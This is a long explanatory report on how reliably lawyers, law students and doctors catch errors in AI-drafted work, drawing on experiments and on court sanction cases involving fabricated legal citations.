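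In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders (lawyers for people accused of crimes who cannot afford one) said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking the AI tool in a legal database whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence on certain conditions, but a lawyer who read the case would find that it did not say this.

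Experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents the user supplies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the outputs, including invented citations, missed legal context and incomplete answers. Experienced lawyers can evidently find many faults when they set out to judge a tool. But the study had no list of known errors to compare with their findings, so it doesn't show how many they missed. A lawyer trying to finish a brief may also check less carefully than one testing software.

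### Errors that law students left in their work

The closest legal evidence comes from a randomised trial of whether newer AI tools improve legal work, run at the law schools of the University of Minnesota and the University of Michigan (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Powered Lawyering*). In an earlier trial, GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

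LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) describes the newer trial, which the researchers first released in March 2025. The 127 students completed six realistic assignments, such as analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. They worked without AI, with Vincent AI (a retrieval-based legal tool from the company vLex), or with o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. The researchers graded the work and counted the hallucinations in it. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, quotes the count for all three conditions:

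| How the students worked | Hallucinations in submitted work | Quality gain on four of the six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | (baseline) |
| With Vincent AI | 3 | 8% to 15% |
| With o1-preview | 11 | about 10% to 28% |

These errors survived whatever checking the students did. To calculate a detection rate, we would also need the number of errors in the original AI output. The table would look the same whether o1-preview gave students 12 hallucinations and they caught one (8%), or it gave them 110 and they caught 99 (90%). Similarly, the low number for Vincent AI may mean that the tool made few errors, that its links to sources helped students find them, or both.

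The numbers are also small. If every student completed every assignment, the researchers read 762 documents and found 18 hallucinations. vLex advertised that its tool produced fewer hallucinations than people working without AI, but the counts were three and four, a difference too small to support that claim. Even the gap between 11 and four could be due to chance. If the two conditions had equal numbers of documents and the same true error rate, and errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The published article's abstract is more careful than the press release and says only that Vincent AI avoided introducing more hallucinations.

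The trial shows that some upper-level law students hand in hallucinations when they use AI, and that some hand in false statements without it. It does not show how practising lawyers would have done with their signatures and licences at stake. The tools also date from 2024. Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that the published version covers 137 students, so the hallucination counts in the final article may differ slightly from those in the press release.

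### Strong memos that got worse

In April 2026, four Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, released the results of another trial, which mainly tested whether relying on AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 second- and third-year students wrote a memo summarising the law from a packet of materials, answered multiple-choice questions on it, wrote a second memo applying the materials to a set of facts, and then revised the second memo. Both groups used AI for the revision, but only one also used it for the first memo.

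In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz discussed the surprising finding that students who had used AI at the start did better later, when they no longer had it. The final task, in which the students revised their memos with AI, is more relevant to checking. The weaker memos improved, but the stronger ones got worse.

Someone who had written a strong memo was well placed to judge the AI's changes, because she had read the materials, worked out the analysis herself, and could compare the new version with her own. If she still accepted changes that made the memo worse, knowing the subject was not enough to make her a good reviewer. This matters for law firms, where a lawyer may ask an AI system to polish a brief she has already checked.

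Regression to the mean could explain some of this pattern. A memo's grade depends partly on luck, such as which grader reads it, so memos with unusually high grades tend to score lower when someone grades a new version, and memos with unusually low grades tend to score higher, even if the revision changes nothing important. A group that revised without AI would have shown how large this effect was, but both groups used AI for the revision.

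The AI could also have lowered a grade without introducing a false statement, by removing a useful distinction or making a precise argument vaguer. The trial is therefore modest evidence that people accept bad rewrites of their own work, but very weak evidence on whether they would notice a fabricated case.

The four professors advise lawyers to use AI mainly for tasks where they can independently assess, explain and build on the output (University of Minnesota Law School, 2026). The Windsor clinic has a similar rule that students should not use what they cannot correct. Both are sensible ways to choose tasks for AI, but a lawyer who follows the professors' advice still has to make the comparison, because the students with the strongest memos were probably the ones most able to assess the changes.

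### Lawyers' suspicion of AI drafts

An experiment from early 2024 offers some evidence that lawyers read an AI draft more sceptically than a colleague's. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students to rate two short Czech documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt for unpaid rent. People had written both documents, but each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated" and the other labelled "human-crafted". The researchers swapped the labels for about half of the participants.

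Participants rated the documents' correctness on a scale from one to five, giving an average of 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Of the 75 participants, 35 rated the supposedly human-written document as more correct, seven rated the supposedly AI-written one higher, and 33 gave both the same score. Students seemed to react more strongly to the label than lawyers did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

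Both documents in the experiment met the legal requirements for acknowledging a debt, so it could measure readers' suspicion of a document's label but not their accuracy in detecting errors. Participants could also give a low score without any extra work. In an office, acting on a suspicion means looking up a dozen court decisions, and a lawyer who says in a survey that she distrusts AI may still sign the brief without checking it at the end of a long day.

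Williams draws on automation research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a tool, from reliance, which means acting on its output. In that research, trust does not determine reliance. The ratings by Harasta and colleagues are evidence about trust, while rules on verification concern reliance.

### Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages

Law lacks a test of whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts, but medicine has come closer to one. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in which about 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify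 Errors in AI Generated Responses* likewise reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous messages on average.

The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without changing anything. They missed the error in about two-thirds of these drafts overall, so they must have edited roughly another quarter and still left the error in. A supervising lawyer should therefore be careful about treating a student's tracked changes as evidence that the student verified the letter. The student may have improved the tone and shortened a paragraph without comparing any of the facts with the file.

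The doctors did not seem to realise how many errors they were missing. Three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Lawyers' reports that an AI tool works well for them deserve caution for the same reason.

These results apply best to routine letters and emails in a legal clinic. A paralegal who approves a follow-up email to a tenant does much the same job as a doctor who approves a reply to a patient. Each reads a short, fluent message with many more waiting, and sends it to someone who probably cannot tell if it is wrong. Both must also already know the correct advice, because the message may cite no source to check it against.

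Reviewing a brief differs from the task in the simulation. A brief's citations show the reviewer where to look, she usually has more time for each document, and an opponent may check her work. But a brief is also much longer, so it has more places for errors. The simulation was small, and its four errors may have been easier or harder to spot than typical ones. The 25% to 35% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for lawyers who cite-check a brief, but it is good reason to doubt that a qualified professional who reads an AI draft will usually notice its errors.

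### What reviewers can compare the draft with

Other medical reviewers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors often produce words that make no sense in context, and a doctor may be able to compare the draft with her own memory of what she or the patient said.

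A smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, points in the same direction. Six doctors used an AI system to write discharge notes for an emergency department, and the researchers audited 50 of its drafts. One draft contained an invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Six reviews of a single error are too few to establish a rate, or to prove that experience made the difference, but the result is consistent with the worry that students and volunteers will miss errors that a supervising lawyer would catch.

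*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently changed specifics such as names, medication doses and test details, which are easy to check against a record or memory. The study examined the edits clinicians made, so it does not show how many wrong details they left uncorrected.

The results of these studies and the patient-message simulation could differ for many reasons, including the kinds of error and the time available. One plausible explanation is that reviewers do better when they know, independently of the draft, what it should say. If so, the associate who took a witness's testimony would review a summary of it better than a colleague who was not there.

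Even knowledgeable reviewers have trouble with omissions. *For the record* explains that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent, which is harder than correcting what is on the page. The audit of discharge notes found six omissions in the 50 drafts. But when the same six doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same items. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't very important. A fair test of AI drafts also needs a comparison with human drafts, because a reviewer can't be expected to restore something she would have left out herself.

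Omissions may be hard for AI reviewers to catch, as well as for people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. AI systems do not get tired or bored as people do, so this suggests that omissions are hard to catch partly by nature, and not only because reviewers lose attention.

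### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, is the most familiar explanation. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* cites an experiment by Lyell and colleagues with software that advises clinicians. The error rate was 86.6% when the software was wrong and 58.8% when it was right. Automation bias would produce such a gap, but the figures do not prove it, because the software may have failed on harder cases. To isolate the bias, we would need the error rate on the same cases without advice.

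The same caution applies to the doctors who missed errors in AI-drafted messages. They may have deferred to the AI, or they may have read so quickly that they would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. The distinction matters little to a firm that only wants to know whether its review is adequate, but it matters more to one choosing a remedy, since a warning about AI would not help a reviewer who reads everything too fast.

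#### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

AI drafts can put a legal reviewer in a similar position. In the Princeton drafting experiment, about one in 15 of GPT-5.1's citations was fabricated or mismatched, compared with about one in 81 for the best version of GPT-4o. A reviewer checking those GPT-4o drafts would open about 80 sound citations for each bad one, and might reasonably start to feel that checking was a waste of time.

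A more accurate tool could then bring less benefit than its error rate suggests. If reviewers caught 90% of the bad citations at the GPT-5.1 rate but only half at the GPT-4o rate, six or seven bad citations in every 1,000 would get through in both cases. These detection rates are invented, and the true decline may be much smaller. Looking up a citation also differs from scanning an image, because an empty search result is hard to overlook even after 80 successful searches, and the greater danger is that the reviewer stops running the searches.

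#### Fluent prose

The 2025 trial suggests that the quality of the prose is a poor guide to accuracy. Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organised and more professional, but the evidence that either improved its accuracy was mixed. The work of students who used o1-preview improved the most in quality but also contained the most hallucinations. A partner who judged these assignments by how well they read would have been unlikely to identify the ones with false statements.

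That is evidence that polish and accuracy don't always go together, but not that lawyers confuse the two. The Czech experiment comes closer to showing this, although Harasta and colleagues did not design it to test the question. One of their documents was about 200 words long, and the other was about 50 words longer and set out the parties and the debt in a more structured way. Both met the legal requirements, yet 34 participants rated the longer one as more correct and only nine preferred the shorter one. The instructions defined correctness to include coherence as well as legal requirements, so some of the 34 may have been rewarding useful detail. Others may have assumed that the fuller document was more accurate.

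AI systems can also express great confidence in wrong answers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict with a confidence score from one to ten. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least nine on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The researchers had told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite conclusion, which may have raised the scores. But lawyers who want firm language for a brief often give similar instructions, so a confident tone is not a reason for a reviewer to check less.

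#### Trust from the first correct items

A reviewer who finds the first ten citations correct may relax before reaching the eleventh. Similarly, Ehrlich nearly filed an invented quotation because he had already checked the case.

Experiments with automated equipment suggest that steady performance has this effect over longer periods. In a flight simulation published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures of an automated monitoring system while they did other tasks. Participants missed many more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Many lawyers also divide their attention among several tasks, but the finding may apply less to a librarian who spends an afternoon on one cite-check.

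The first citations in a brief are a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest. Briefs often begin with settled rules, such as the standard for dismissing a case, and cite famous decisions that language models usually get right. Citations for the disputed point tend to come later, and models are more likely to invent these. A reviewer who starts at the top and gradually relaxes therefore checks the later citations least carefully.

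Bad experiences may make people trust AI less and check its output more often. Harasta and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, published in 2015, in which people lost confidence in a computer forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check AI-generated citations against published reports. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

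John and colleagues suggest that students learn to verify after finding a fabricated citation. This is plausible, but causation could also run the other way. Students usually discover that a citation is fabricated by checking it, so those who check most will also find the most fabrications. Some of those who reported none may have missed several. The figures are also the students' own estimates of their habits, and the survey did not test whether they could find an error.

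The survey casts some doubt on the idea that fear of punishment is enough. While 81.6% of the students said they knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could put them in contempt, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Many students who knew about the penalty must therefore have had little instruction in how to avoid it.

### Does human review give false assurance?

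Rules on legal AI generally rely on a person to catch the errors. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that individual judges can choose to apply. It requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to "carefully review" any filing they prepared with AI and make sure it contains no fabricated material. Their signature certifies that they have done so. Williams observes that the signature shows that someone accepted responsibility for the filing, but not that the review was good.

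In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that these policies assume people can do this job, while the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless because they give the public a false sense of security about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for failures to the person overseeing the algorithm. He proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

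The obvious reply is that a lawyer has a much easier task than many of the people Green is concerned with. A lawyer can check a citation by opening the decision, whereas a judge who receives a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will commit another crime can only compare it with her own prediction. Williams makes a similar comparison with airline pilots, arguing that a lawyer can examine the output before relying on it and is obliged to verify independently whatever she can.

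This reply is convincing for fabricated cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers, because the reviewer can check them against published decisions without good intuitions about when AI systems fail. It is less convincing for misrepresented authorities. The reviewer can still open the source, but she has to read it properly and decide whether it supports the sentence, and if she is tired she may see what the draft led her to expect.

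The reply largely fails for omissions, since there is no citation to open. Williams goes further and argues that no review of the output can find what is missing, even in principle, so the lawyer must redo the work. That is somewhat too strong, because a housing lawyer may notice at once that a letter does not mention a doctor's note, and a student who interviewed the client may remember a dog that the draft leaves out. But both would be relying on knowledge from outside the draft, and a reviewer without it would have to repeat the research or the interview.

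Lawyers also don't always check what they could. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case from a federal court in Mississippi. The law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams blames the policy because it didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required. A more detailed policy could help a lawyer who checked too little, but not one who ignored the policy.

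Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a rule that only tells someone to review or approve the draft. The doctors in the patient-message simulation also reviewed their drafts. The criticism applies less to a rule that tells the reviewer to open every cited decision and every page of the record that the draft relies on. A supervisor can repeat a sample of those steps to see whether the reviewer missed anything. It is also reasonable to ask law firms for the evidence Green demands. A firm could plant errors in drafts and measure how many its reviewers catch before telling clients that human review makes its AI drafts safe.

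People without lawyers benefit least from being able to look up sources. Under New York's model rule, they should review documents as carefully as a lawyer would, although many have no legal database subscription and no training in reading court decisions. Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of legal writing that AI produces for them.

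## How did false citations get past the lawyers who were sanctioned?

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court cases that involved AI hallucinations because he could find little data on them. His public database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It had listed 2,203 when Demir cited it in October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

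Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Charlotin explains on the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that a case generally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough.

Many of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers, so the number of failed reviews by lawyers is much smaller than his total. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, wrote in October 2025 that people representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases (quoted on Willison's weblog). The barrister Matthew Lee found a similar pattern in the UK. His *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* describes an early count of 38 decisions, of which 21 involved people without lawyers and 10 involved lawyers.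 His list had grown to 100 by late October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), though it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

### Why the database cannot give a detection rate

The database cannot show how often lawyers catch false citations, because the ones they remove before filing never reach a court. It also misses many of the ones that do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three likely reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention every one that is noticed, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could find them.

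The trend is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But the count would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully or if judges grew tired of remarking on the problem. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, and Charlotin may still add cases to the latest quarters as people report them.

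Individual decisions are more informative because judges often order the lawyer to explain how the document was written. The lawyers are trying to avoid a penalty, and some of their explanations are untrue. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York lawyer wrote that she manually cross-checked case names, docket numbers and citations against legal databases. The magistrate judge found this obviously false, because manually checking any of the fabricated citations would have exposed it at once, and fined her $2,500 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026). A federal prosecutor told another court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly breached his duty of candour (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a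 Fake Case*, 2026).

With that caution, recent cases show four ways that checking failed. Nobody checked the citations, each lawyer relied on someone else to check them, an AI system changed the text after the research was done, or the firm had policies and expertise that did not prevent the errors. Some cases involve more than one of these failures.

### No person checked the citations

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in the federal court in Manhattan, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases. Fourteen of them did not exist, and he misattributed quotations to others. Under oath that August, he said he had found his cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never cite-checked it himself (National Law Review, 2026).

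A language model that reviews a brief without opening a case law database can judge only whether a citation looks right, and fabricated citations usually do. The three reviews may also have added some of the false cases, since a model asked to review a text will often rewrite it.

An internet search could also have supplied the false citations, because search engines now place AI-written answers above the ordinary results. A lawyer who has only read such an answer may honestly believe that he has searched for the case. An English prosecutor seems to have got an invented case this way. She cited it to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, according to an extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

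When Judge Katherine Failla ordered the lawyer in *Flycatcher* to explain his first brief, his response also appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. While that matter was still pending, he submitted a reply brief that cited another non-existent case. He admitted that he could have used legal research tools through a bar library. In February 2026 Failla found that he had acted in bad faith, because he either knew that the law did not support his citations or had deliberately avoided finding out. She struck out the defendant's papers and entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case.

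In October 2026 Failla also ordered the defendant's lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the opposing attorney, who had uncovered the false citations. That attorney had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because the defendant's lawyer practised alone and had limited means.

In a personal injury case in Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Edwards fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

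The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer suspicious of every other quotation in the brief. Instead, he had the tool that made the mistakes fix only the ones the clerk had found. If the clerk had also seen the second draft, they might well have caught some of the seven mistakes.

Even a lawyer who has been sanctioned for false citations may file again without checking them. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, a Pennsylvania federal case, a judge had already sanctioned the defendants' lawyer for citing made-up cases when he filed another motion citing at least one. He had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions by then. He argued that he had rushed because he thought his time to object was about to expire, and that the judge's standing order on AI did not clearly require "human verification only". Judge Kai Scott rejected both arguments, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It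 Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026). She would readily have given him more time if he had asked. The case involves one unusually persistent lawyer, so it does not show that sanctions fail in general.

### Each lawyer relied on another

A US lawyer appearing in a court where he is not admitted usually needs local counsel, a lawyer admitted there who joins him on the case. Judge Kearney (2026) explains in *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com* that members of his court's bar swear to ensure that the out-of-town lawyer follows the rules. In practice, the visiting lawyer often writes the brief, and the local lawyer contributes knowledge of the court. The visiting lawyer can then expect the local lawyer to catch any problems, while the local lawyer assumes that whoever wrote the brief has read the cases.

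*2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware federal magistrate judge's ruling, reported in November 2026, on a 2025 brief that contained AI-generated authorities. The judge found that all three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he still took responsibility for the errors.

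The late delivery explains why he did not check the brief, and it may be why the judge spared him. But the court could still have been misled if no one had noticed the false authorities. A local lawyer who receives a long brief an hour before the deadline cannot read every case in it, but he can still ask for an extension or refuse to sign.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which a firm's written policy failed, both parties filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer sponsored by a local lawyer wrote the briefs. The plaintiff's local lawyer discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but did not look up the citations. The city's local lawyer did not know that the motions were being filed, and had given his colleague permission in advance to add his signature. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both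 Sides* (2026) quotes the judge describing this role as "serving as a rubberstamp".

The judge found that the plaintiff's local lawyer had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. She still disqualified all four lawyers, leaving both clients without counsel, and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in that court for two years, according to FindLaw. Discussing the substance of a brief is a normal way for two experienced lawyers to review it. This tests whether the argument makes sense, but it won't expose a fabricated case that fits the argument.

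Adding more lawyers to a filing's signature block does not ensure that anyone checks its citations. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com*, five lawyers appeared in the signature blocks of filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities that nobody had checked. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held that all five had violated Rule 11, although it released one of them from further sanctions. If each lawyer assumed that another had checked the citations, the extra names made it less likely that anyone would check them.

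In another Manhattan case, *LiveVideo*, a lawyer let other people use his electronic filing account to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One still contained the chatbot's introductory line, with the words "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Even someone who only proofread the paper would probably have noticed it. National Law Review reports that the judge awarded $85,056 in fees and costs in June 2026, for a long series of abusive filings as well as the AI errors.

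English practice separates the two jobs more formally. A solicitor deals with the client and usually instructs a barrister to draft the court documents and argue the case. In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, Haringey Law Centre represented a homeless man challenging the local council's refusal to house him. Its barrister drafted the grounds of the claim and cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre relied on her draft without checking the cases.

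When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre dismissed the problem as cosmetic errors. The barrister denied that she had used AI. In June 2025 the High Court concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. It referred both her and the solicitor to their professional regulators. The court heard the case together with *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI.

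Because the barrister did not admit using AI, *Ayinde* is weaker evidence about AI than its reputation suggests, but it is much better evidence about reliance on other people's work. A charity with few lawyers has good reasons to trust a specialist barrister on housing law and cannot afford to pay for the same research twice. But it could have looked up five case names without repeating the research. Lee notes that the judges emphasised leadership, training and regulation across the profession as well as individual responsibility.

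### The text changed after the research

In *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*, an appeal before the Connecticut Supreme Court, Kosel Equity's lawyer gave a different explanation in February 2026. The lawyer had researched the brief on Lexis and written a draft, then used ChatGPT to organise it, avoid repeating arguments and keep it within the word limit. The filed brief contained errors, including in its quotations. After comparing the quotations with their sources by hand, the lawyer filed a list of corrections, and the court then asked how AI had been used. In the answer, reproduced in Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap*, the lawyer admitted filing the brief without noticing that the AI had "intuitively made changes" to it.

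If this account is accurate, the errors were not in the original draft, so a careful cite-check of that draft could not have caught them. When a lawyer asks a model to shorten a brief, it may also shorten the quotations and leave the quotation marks in place. The lawyer remembers reading the cases and so may not check the quotations again.

The account comes from the person responsible for the errors, who had an obvious reason to blame an editing accident rather than poor research. Lexis also has AI features that can make mistakes. But the explanation is plausible because language models do change text they weren't asked to change, as Ehrlich's examples of factual drift showed.

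A test by Midwest Frontier AI, a company that trains lawyers to use AI, shows how small a model's changes to its source can be. The author asked a model to turn course notes into slides. The notes said that an opposing lawyer had identified a fake case and that a judge had called it "a mutant citation". The slide said that the opposing lawyer had identified "mutant citations". The model had attributed the judge's words to the lawyer and turned one citation into several. The author, who knew the material well, thought the mistake would have been easy to miss.

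Formatting can also introduce false citations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) recounts a Reuters report on a music copyright case in California, in which a Latham & Watkins lawyer representing Anthropic used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to produce a citation for a real academic journal article. The citation had a false title and false authors. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert witness in Minnesota had left notes in his draft reminding himself to add citations. He believed that ChatGPT had treated the notes as instructions and invented academic articles, which he didn't notice when he pasted the edited text back into his document.

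### Firm policies and expertise did not prevent the errors

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. Blaze News, citing the New York Times, reports that some were fake passages from real cases and that the firm described others as clerical. The account does not explain how the errors got past the firm's own review, but it shows that a firm with far more money and staff than most clinics can still file fabricated quotations.

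*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, is better documented. In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a lawyer at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief that contained fabricated citations, quotations and legal propositions. According to Brinsa, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense his arguments and left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations.

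It is unclear whether Rollo broke a firm rule, since the point of trialing a tool is to use it before it is approved. His expertise did not protect him, perhaps because a lawyer can know that AI systems invent citations without knowing which ones are invented. Someone still had to compare the revised text with the opinions, and Rollo had to do it himself if he was going to sign.

The defendants pointed out the errors on January 27, and the plaintiffs' side filed a corrected brief the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks from the false passages but kept the descriptions of the law. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always share its financial interests. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) pointed out in *Leiske v. Kidd* that *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit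 and does not mention that idea. Ehrlich had been able to repair his invented quotation by deleting the quotation marks only because he had read the case and knew that the sentence was an accurate paraphrase.

Rollo then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied in July that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered Rollo to explain who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether he himself had read the opinions before filing the correction. She also asked the firm for its written AI policies. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in November she ordered Rollo to pay the court $2,500 and decided not to penalise the firm.

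A policy on AI use can also fail to cover a lawyer who signs a filing that someone else wrote. The plaintiff's local lawyer in *Withers* told the judge that her firm had such a policy and that she did not use AI herself. Both statements may have been true, but the false citations came from a lawyer outside her firm. A rule that applies to every filing a lawyer signs, regardless of who wrote it or what tools they used, would have covered her.

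### Opponents and judges as a last check

The cases differ in who found the false citations:

| Case | Where checking failed | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher* | Three AI reviews, no cite-check by a person | Opposing lawyer |
| Louisiana injury case | AI corrected its own draft | Law clerk in the first draft, judge in the filed brief |
| *Bunce* | No check before filing | Opposing side |
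| Delaware local counsel ruling | Three lawyers, late delivery to local counsel | Court |
| *Ayinde* | Law centre relied on its barrister | Opposing lawyers |
| *Kosel Equity* | ChatGPT edited the brief after the research | Not reported, but the lawyer filed the corrections |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Leiske* | AI revised the brief, signer delegated the cite-check | Opposing lawyers |

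Opponents found the errors in half of these cases and in many others. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), a federal case in Utah, the school district's lawyers discovered two non-existent cases and one false quotation in the parents' filings. In *Flycatcher*, Judge Failla gave opponents a financial reason to look for such errors. She treated the time spent investigating the fake cases as a service to the court and made the lawyer who had cited them pay for that time.

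The public record includes only the false citations that somebody found, so we cannot conclude from it that opponents find most of them. Opponents also check more thoroughly in some cases than in others. A tenant without a lawyer, for example, may have no database for checking her landlord's brief. In *Withers*, lawyers on both sides had failed to check their own citations, so neither client could safely assume that the other side's lawyers would be more careful.

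Lawyers sometimes keep citing fake cases after being caught. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer found six fake cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in his defence. By the end, the court papers contained 23 fake citations.

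Judges found the errors in the Louisiana and Delaware cases, but they have limited time and can make the same mistakes. According to TechNewsWorld, two federal judges withdrew their own AI-assisted opinions after lawyers pointed out hallucinated citations. Courts may therefore fail to catch false citations that lawyers miss.

The outcome of a case does not show whether its citations were sound, so a firm that judged its checking by whether it won would miss errors in the cases it won. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won the point their faulty brief addressed, and Will affirmed the earlier ruling in their favour six days after the defendants exposed the errors. The lawyer in Louisiana also won part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

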